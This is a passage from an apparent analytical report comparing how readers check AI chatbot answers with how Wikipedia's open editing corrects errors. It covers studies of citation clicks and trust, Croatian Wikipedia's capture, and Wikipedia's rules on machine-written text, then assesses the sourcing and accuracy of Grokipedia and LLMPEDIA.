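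That is more than Wikipedia's 0.29%, but people use a search engine to find a page to visit, whereas a Wikipedia article is often the page they wanted. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but this doesn't prove that the overviews caused it.

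People report much more checking than these records show. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. These users may be unusually keen on news, and a chatbot is a different product from a search page. But the Reuters Institute warns in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) that such answers depend on people's memory and their wish to make a good impression. It also found that chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news.

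Even people asked to judge an answer often ignore its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but people who haven't been asked to assess accuracy probably check even less.

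### How citations affect trust

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. The researchers randomly assigned 785 participants to see the answers with references and 814 to see the same answers without any. References raised trust by an average of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

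In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Participants generally had to open the link to discover the problem, so this result mostly reflects how little they checked. It doesn't show that people who notice a bad source still trust the answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with no citations, one or five. Some citations were links from a Google search for the finished answer, and others were random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though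 less than relevant ones did.

Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The people who looked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the mismatch between the links and the answer may not have lowered their trust.

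Good sources can improve people's decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered hard, two-choice factual questions with help from Theta, an AI that was wrong half the time. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants could use them to catch Theta's mistakes. The table gives the share of participants' answers that agreed with Theta's.

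| Theta's response | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right answer, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong answer, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations made them more likely to accept both. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open one, which could explain part of the gap.

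Showing the evidence within the answer may help people check claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that show the steps of a data analysis in a floating window. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with computer code or no explanation. A chatbot could show the relevant passage from a web page in the same way, though the experiments covered only claims about data.

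Whether an answer cites a source is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its responses and was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time. The two rates showed no clear relationship across all six chatbots, but six is too few to rule one out.

### Shared articles and private answers

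Wikipedia can work even if most readers miss its errors, because they all read the same text. Suppose the article on the fictional Harrow Point lighthouse gives the wrong date for the electric lamp, and each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and correcting it. One correction fixes the date for every later reader, unless someone changes it back. If a chatbot gave the same wrong date to everyone who asked, and its users were just as likely to notice, each correction would help only the person who made it.

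With N readers and a probability q that each one corrects the error, the expected number of people misled is:

- shared article: (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N) ÷ q
- private answers: N × (1 − q)

| People who read the date | Misled by the shared article | Misled by private answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 950 | About 1,000 |
| 100,000 | About 10,000 | 99,990 |
| 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 999,900 |

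Sharing helps a lot on a popular page but hardly at all on an obscure one. With 1,000 readers, the chance that anyone corrects the date is only about 10%. This fits the false Seigenthaler biography, which few articles linked to, and the long-lived hoaxes that typically had three views a day. Patrollers and watchlists make a correction more likely because they don't depend on ordinary readers finding the error.

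Even a very low click rate can produce a lot of checking when the audience is large. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's references received more than 14 million clicks in one month of 2019.

People also can't see what a chatbot says about them in a stranger's private conversation, so they may never find out about a false accusation. Seigenthaler could demand the removal of the accusation against him because he could read it on Wikipedia.

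A developer could make answers more like Wikipedia articles by publishing them and letting anyone correct them. But people ask the same question in many ways, so most published answers would have few readers, as in the first row of the table. Combining the answers to one question on a single page would bring in more readers, but the result would nearly be an encyclopedia. Questions about someone's health or debts would have to stay private.

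Another option is to pool users' reports of errors. OpenAI already tests its models on such reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on these tests, but that doesn't show that the reports caused the improvement.

Showing users one another's ratings is riskier. Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, though the researchers had picked the percentages at random. Because each AI answer is unique, the rating applied to a whole topic and could not warn users about a particular sentence. People can also abuse such a system. The owner of the hotel near Harrow Point could file 50 reports to insist on 1911, and someone would have to decide whether to believe them.

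The third option is to correct a shared store of knowledge that many models consult, such as Wikipedia. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, small models usually followed the retrieved passages, so correcting an article should fix many of the answers that draw on it. The correction won't help when the model answers from its parameters or when the search finds the hotel's web pages instead. A shared store also gives its editors a lot of influence, which is dangerous if they are dishonest.

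### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Editors who objected faced reverts, bans and blocks. The Serbian edition seems to have largely escaped this, despite facing similar threats and sharing much of the Croatian edition's language and culture. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions also seem to have largely escaped it.

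An interview study in the US National Science Foundation's public archive asks why. It draws on members of these communities and on people who worked across Wikipedia's editions, and proposes that three features together left the Croatian edition open to capture:

- It seemed a valuable target.
- Its bureaucracy was not very open in the early years.
- Its community preferred informal organisation based on personalities to formal rules and roles.

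Croatian Wikipedia had the same page histories, talk pages and reverts that help honest editors on other editions, but they did not prevent the capture. Editors could see in a page history that an administrator had removed a well-sourced correction, but they risked a ban if they restored it. The administrators could suppress accurate text with the tools that other editions use against vandalism.

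The comparison is good evidence that wiki software alone doesn't make an encyclopedia reliable, but much weaker evidence about which kind of governance does. The three features occurred together in the Croatian edition, so the study can't show whether one or two would have been enough. A comparison of two editions also can't rule out chance, such as who happened to become an administrator first. In addition, the explanation comes from interviews with people who knew how events had turned out. A stronger test would be to check whether other editions with the same three features were more prone to capture.

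Wikipedia's editions should offer plenty of variation to study. According to another paper in the same archive, the five largest have developed increasingly different sets of rules, even though editing activity concentrates on the rules they share.

### Why open editing might produce reliable text

Philosophers have tried to explain how a text that anyone can change becomes reliable at all. Lageard and Paternotte (2018), in *Trolls, bans and reverts*, discuss five explanations:

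- **The wisdom of crowds.** Individual errors cancel out when many people contribute. This works for averaging independent guesses at one number, but an error in one paragraph of an article doesn't cancel an error in another.
- **An elite.** A few reliable and very active editors make up for everyone else. The difficulty is that anyone can delete their work.
- **Transparency.** Public histories expose manipulation and make it easy to undo.
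- **Policy.** Rules on sources and neutrality improve the text. Editors can break these rules, but the rules help others spot the problem.
- **Administration.** Administrators ban people who do damage.

The two philosophers compared some of these explanations by simulating a single article as a list of true and false statements. Honest users add statements that may be wrong and delete statements they recognise as false. Disinformers add false statements and delete true ones. Trolls also add false statements, but they delete at random and act more often than anyone else. The philosophers then let honest users restore an earlier version, added an administration that bans offenders, or did both.

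| Users at the start | Tools | What happens to the article |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Neither | It becomes reliable |
| Half disinformers | Neither | False statements accumulate |
| Half disinformers | Bans | It becomes reliable |
| Half trolls | Bans | The few remaining trolls still cause mass deletions |
| 5% trolls | Reverts | It becomes reliable |
| Half trolls | Bans and reverts | It becomes reliable |

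Bans reduce the number of trolls, and reverts repair the damage the remaining trolls do. Reverts stop working once trolls make up more than about 10% of users. Adding an elite to a population with many disinformers didn't solve the problem, and neither did having honest users spend more time checking. Lageard and Paternotte conclude that a combination of tools and administration may explain Wikipedia's reliability better than any single factor.

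They present this only as a possible explanation. The simulation assumes that honest users never delete a true statement, which makes their task easier. They defend this assumption by pointing out that deleting sourced text is likely to get an editor into trouble under the verifiability policy. But the simulated statements have no sources, so the model doesn't test whether citations make an article more reliable.

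A more serious problem is that the simulated administration bans only users whose edits really were harmful, whereas Croatian administrators banned people who objected to disinformation. The model therefore shows what bans can achieve when administrators are honest and accurate, but not how a community keeps them that way.

### Who would check AI answers

Developers are in the best position to correct a model, because they can change its training, search tool or instructions for all users at once. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since customers may leave an unreliable service. But Li and Aral found that references raised trust about equally whether or not one of them was bad, so a developer can gain trust by adding citations without checking that they are sound. They also found that highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust by 0.16 points, which gives a developer a reason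 to hide its model's uncertainty.

Outside auditors can check claims that a developer would prefer to ignore. How hard they look probably depends on who pays them. An auditor the developer hires may want the contract renewed. An academic can build a career on finding failures but gets little credit for checking later that someone fixed them. Auditors also need to see real answers, which raises privacy problems, and they usually can't correct the errors they find.

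Users have a strong reason to check a claim when a mistake could hurt them. A patient might verify a dose, but few people would check the date a lighthouse got electric light. Reporting an error takes time and does little for the person reporting it, who already knows the right answer. On Wikipedia, volunteers can see their correction appear for everyone. Tran and colleagues' research on Flagged Revisions suggests that this matters to some editors, who objected to losing instant publication.

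The people and organisations that an answer describes or cites often have the most to lose from an error. A newspaper would want to know if a chatbot had invented a story and attributed it to the paper. It could check many more answers if developers let it search them, with users' questions removed, for claims that cite its work. But these parties have their own interests. The hotel would report every answer that gave 1913, so someone neutral would still have to read Marsh's book.

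Other models can check far more answers than people can, but they may make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. The developer also still decides which flags to act on. If it runs the only complaints process too, a user who disagrees with its decision cannot appeal to anyone else. Editors on Croatian Wikipedia had a similar problem when the administrators they were complaining about could block them. An independent body that could order corrections would reduce this risk if outsiders could inspect and challenge its decisions.

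## Machine-written text in encyclopedias

People paste chatbot answers into Wikipedia, where other editors can question, rewrite or delete them. Developers and researchers have also published whole encyclopedias that a model wrote.

### What volunteers find on Wikipedia

In 2023 some Wikipedia editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair machine-written text. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* quotes them describing the problem as "unsourced, poorly-written AI-generated content". But text with footnotes can be just as bad. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that AI text may cite a real source but misdescribe it, as 林 reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026). For instance, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* had machine-written paragraphs that cited real works in German and French. Both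 works were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

The project's guide suggests starting with a sentence that looks suspicious, reading its source, and then checking the same editor's other recent additions. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing warns editors against only fixing odd formatting or broken markup, because the unsupported claims would remain and be harder to find.

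Because of chatbots, editors can also no longer rely on coherent writing as a sign that a contributor knows the subject, as longtime editor Sage Ross explains in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

### Wiki Education's student articles

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post from January 2026, gives some of the most detailed published figures on machine-written articles. Wiki Education teaches students and academics to edit, and brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Ross, its chief technology officer, ran all 3,078 new articles from its courses since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month reading those articles.

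Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, fewer than expected. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-sounding sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

That looks much worse than Walden and colleagues' result for Wikipedia biographies, but the two studies counted differently. Wiki Education also read only the articles that Pangram had flagged, and beginners can cite badly without a chatbot. To find out how much worse chatbots made the citations, reviewers would have to read flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses without knowing which were which.

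The findings are clearer evidence about how well Wikipedia's ordinary checks work. Any editor, including patrollers, could review and correct these articles, yet Wiki Education's staff still had to clean them up in 2025. Most of the edits they reverted had looked acceptable at first glance.

In mid-2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits in near real time and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. Staff now remove flagged text from live articles. The text can return only if the participant confirms every claim by quoting the paragraph it came from, which is more than Wikipedia's policy requires.

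In autumn 2025, 5% of participants added text to live articles that the detector, Pangram, flagged. Staff had expected 25% based on the earlier trend. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a July update, reports that just above 10% of student work was flagged, down from a peak in spring 2025. The guidance may well have helped, but the 25% is a projection, and there was no control group to compare against. Students who know about the detector can also disguise their text, and Wiki Education cannot reliably measure how much Pangram misses.

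Newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. Ross said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a specific claim to a specific source. A chatbot that writes first and finds a source afterwards would make this kind of error, though nobody recorded how the students' chatbots worked. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, said he could always find a verification failure in flagged text, but a determined reader could probably find one in many human-written articles too.

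Students had more success using chatbots for research. In seven classes, 87% of 102 anonymous survey responses described the tools as helpful, for example in finding sources or identifying gaps in an article.

### English Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule, G15, that lets an administrator delete a machine-written page without the usual week of discussion if it has clear signs that nobody reviewed the text. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists signs such as leftover phrases like "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and citations to papers that don't exist or concern an unrelated subject. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the rule, which is that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them.

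G15 is deliberately narrow. According to 林, administrators must rule out typing errors and dead links, one bad citation is not enough, and a high detector score is not a valid reason for deletion. The page's creator can also object. A machine-written article on the fictional Harrow Point lighthouse would probably fall outside the rule if it cited Marsh's real book, even if none of the cited pages supported the text.

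Editors next restricted machine-written text itself. Their first guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, dates from 24 November 2025 and covered only new articles written from scratch. On 20 March 2026 they extended it to all article content. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Workload was one reason, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about machine-written text were overwhelming editors.

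Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. Sanctions against an editor require more evidence than a suspicious style, because some people's own writing resembles a chatbot's.

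Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors revert a known AI user's contributions without reviewing each one, which reverses the usual burden of proof for text that already has a source. Editors may do this if the user has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive or has agreed to the clean-up, or if other editors have reached a consensus for removal. The edits must also fit the timing and pattern of ones that are very likely machine-written. Anyone may restore the text after checking it closely against its sources.

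This will delete some sound text, but checking everything takes a lot of time. Wiki Education's staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the articles' creators had spent on them.

Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text from ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots. The editor recognises the text from information that comes with the paste, so it will miss text pasted without that information. People can keep the text but have to give a reason.

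Unlike Reference Check in its experiments, the ban and the deletion rules applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether they improved sourcing.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, in October 2025. It opened with 885,279 articles, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2025). *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a study of encyclopedias written by models, reports that xAI has not disclosed its method. Saeed and Razniewski take the close match with Wikipedia's wording as a sign that Grok partly rewrites text it has retrieved. At launch, readers could report errors to Grok, but xAI did not explain how it decided on corrections.

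Grokipedia's operator promotes it mainly as an answer to bias. The operator promised freedom from "wokeness", according to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025*, and Musk said that version 1.0 would be ten times better than the first release. The programmer Eric S. Raymond thought Grokipedia's entry on him was much better than Wikipedia's, although he found a factual error in it. Another early user complained that several general articles leaned left and that the one on Egypt neglected the country's history in favour of politics.

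Grokipedia cites sources less densely than Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared two sets of matching articles. For Wikipedia's most-revised articles, Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. For 200 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, the figures were 24.0 and 20.5. The gap may be wider in the first set because those articles attract more disputes, in which editors demand citations.

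Studies disagree about the kinds of sources Grokipedia uses. *Epistemic Substitution* found that academic works and news made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared each site's 100 most-cited domains and found that Grokipedia cited notably more academic sources than Wikipedia, and more user-generated ones. Both findings can be true if Grokipedia draws its academic sources from a few large sites while Wikipedia's are spread across many small ones. The studies also used different articles.

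Saeed and Razniewski compared the accuracy of Grokipedia and LLMPEDIA on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. LLMPEDIA is their own encyclopedia, which models write from their parameters alone. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, split each article into up to ten atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then against 133 selected web domains.

| Evidence | Encyclopedia | Supported | Contradicted | Could not be checked |
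|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia | LLMPEDIA | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Selected websites | Grokipedia | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| Selected websites | LLMPEDIA | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

These figures can't show whether Grokipedia is less accurate than Wikipedia. The first comparison used Wikipedia as the answer key, and the second didn't score Wikipedia's articles. If Grok had corrected a mistake in Wikipedia, the first comparison would have counted the correction as false. Grokipedia's articles were also more than three times as long as LLMPEDIA's, so the ten claims may have included more obscure details.

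Accuracy figures do not settle the argument about bias either. In another experiment, Saeed and Razniewski told models to write from a left-leaning, conservative or neutral point of view. The left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" more often than the conservative ones. Yet among claims that the evidence could confirm or refute, the share that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between viewpoints. A company that controls a model's instructions could therefore slant every article without introducing many more factual errors.

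Errors in Grokipedia can also spread if other AI systems cite it. Taha Yasseri, who has compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia, warns that citing such sources risks reinforcing their errors because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability", Trinity College Dublin reports.

### LLMPEDIA and claims nobody can check

To build LLMPEDIA, Saeed and Razniewski asked a model for an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for articles on the subjects that article linked to, and so on. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote roughly a million articles this way, and two open-weight models wrote most of the rest. None of the models could search for sources.

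The public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The checker searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's wording could not influence what it found. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Subjects more links away from Bush were generally more obscure, and the share with a Wikipedia article fell from 100% at one link to 51% at six.

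| Links from Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Could not be checked | Possible share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2–6% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 1–16% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 1–20% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 1–27% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 1–31% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 1–44% |

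The lower figure in the last column is calculated as if every claim the checker couldn't settle were true, and the upper figure as if all of them were false.

The supported share fell from 94% to 56%, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. The 94% comes from only ten articles, but the decline continues through the larger groups. In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model did not produce more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence was too limited to verify the model's knowledge. In a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), they write more cautiously that the unsettled claims could be knowledge or plausible hallucination.

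The cautious reading is better because a checker can contradict a false claim only if a source covers the same detail. If GPT-5 mini invented the year a minor engineer changed jobs, a short Wikipedia article would probably not mention the year, and the claim would count as unsettled. The share of contradicted claims could therefore stay flat even if the model was making up far more.

Some of the unsettled claims are true. On the page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and other websites supported five of the six it left unsettled. This page may not be typical, because the researchers chose it as a demonstration and academic conferences are well documented online. A closely related model, GPT-5 thinking mini, gave more wrong answers than right ones on SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini's error rate in its articles may be lower,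 because it could select which claims to include rather than having to answer set questions.

The audit's percentages also exclude subjects without usable evidence. These are the most likely to be problematic, since LLMPEDIA may contain articles about people or things that don't exist. Of 433 sampled subjects missing from Wikipedia, 28% had no usable evidence on the selected websites either.

The checker was fairly reliable. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with about nine in ten of those that called a claim supported or unsettled. But when only 1% or 2% of claims are found to be contradicted, even a few missed contradictions per hundred would raise that share substantially.

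On Wikipedia, an editor could delete an unsettled claim without deciding whether it was knowledge or invention.

### Which checks each encyclopedia had

| | Machine text on Wikipedia | Grokipedia | LLMPEDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Footnotes, often to real works that don't support the text | Footnotes | None consulted while writing |
| How the text was made | The history records who added it, but not the prompt | Undisclosed | Prompts and articles are public |
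| Checking | Volunteers, with detectors and special deletion rules | Undisclosed | A model checked a sample and published its verdicts |
| Correction | Any editor can change or remove it | Readers could report errors at launch | A fixed research snapshot |

These cases can't show how much each check helps, because the models, subjects and instructions also differed. Grokipedia might have fewer citations per 1,000 words because no community demands them, or because its articles are longer.

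LLMPEDIA shows that an encyclopedia can be open without its errors being corrected. Anyone can see which of its sampled claims the evidence contradicts, but those claims stay in the articles. Anyone could correct Wikipedia's flagged student articles, but this made little difference until somebody read the sources.

In a controlled test, one model would write articles on a few hundred subjects, and researchers would randomly divide the articles into groups. They might publish one group online unchanged, a second after someone had compared every claim with its source, and a third on a wiki that volunteers could edit. Six months later, reviewers who didn't know which group an article came from would compare its claims with the sources.
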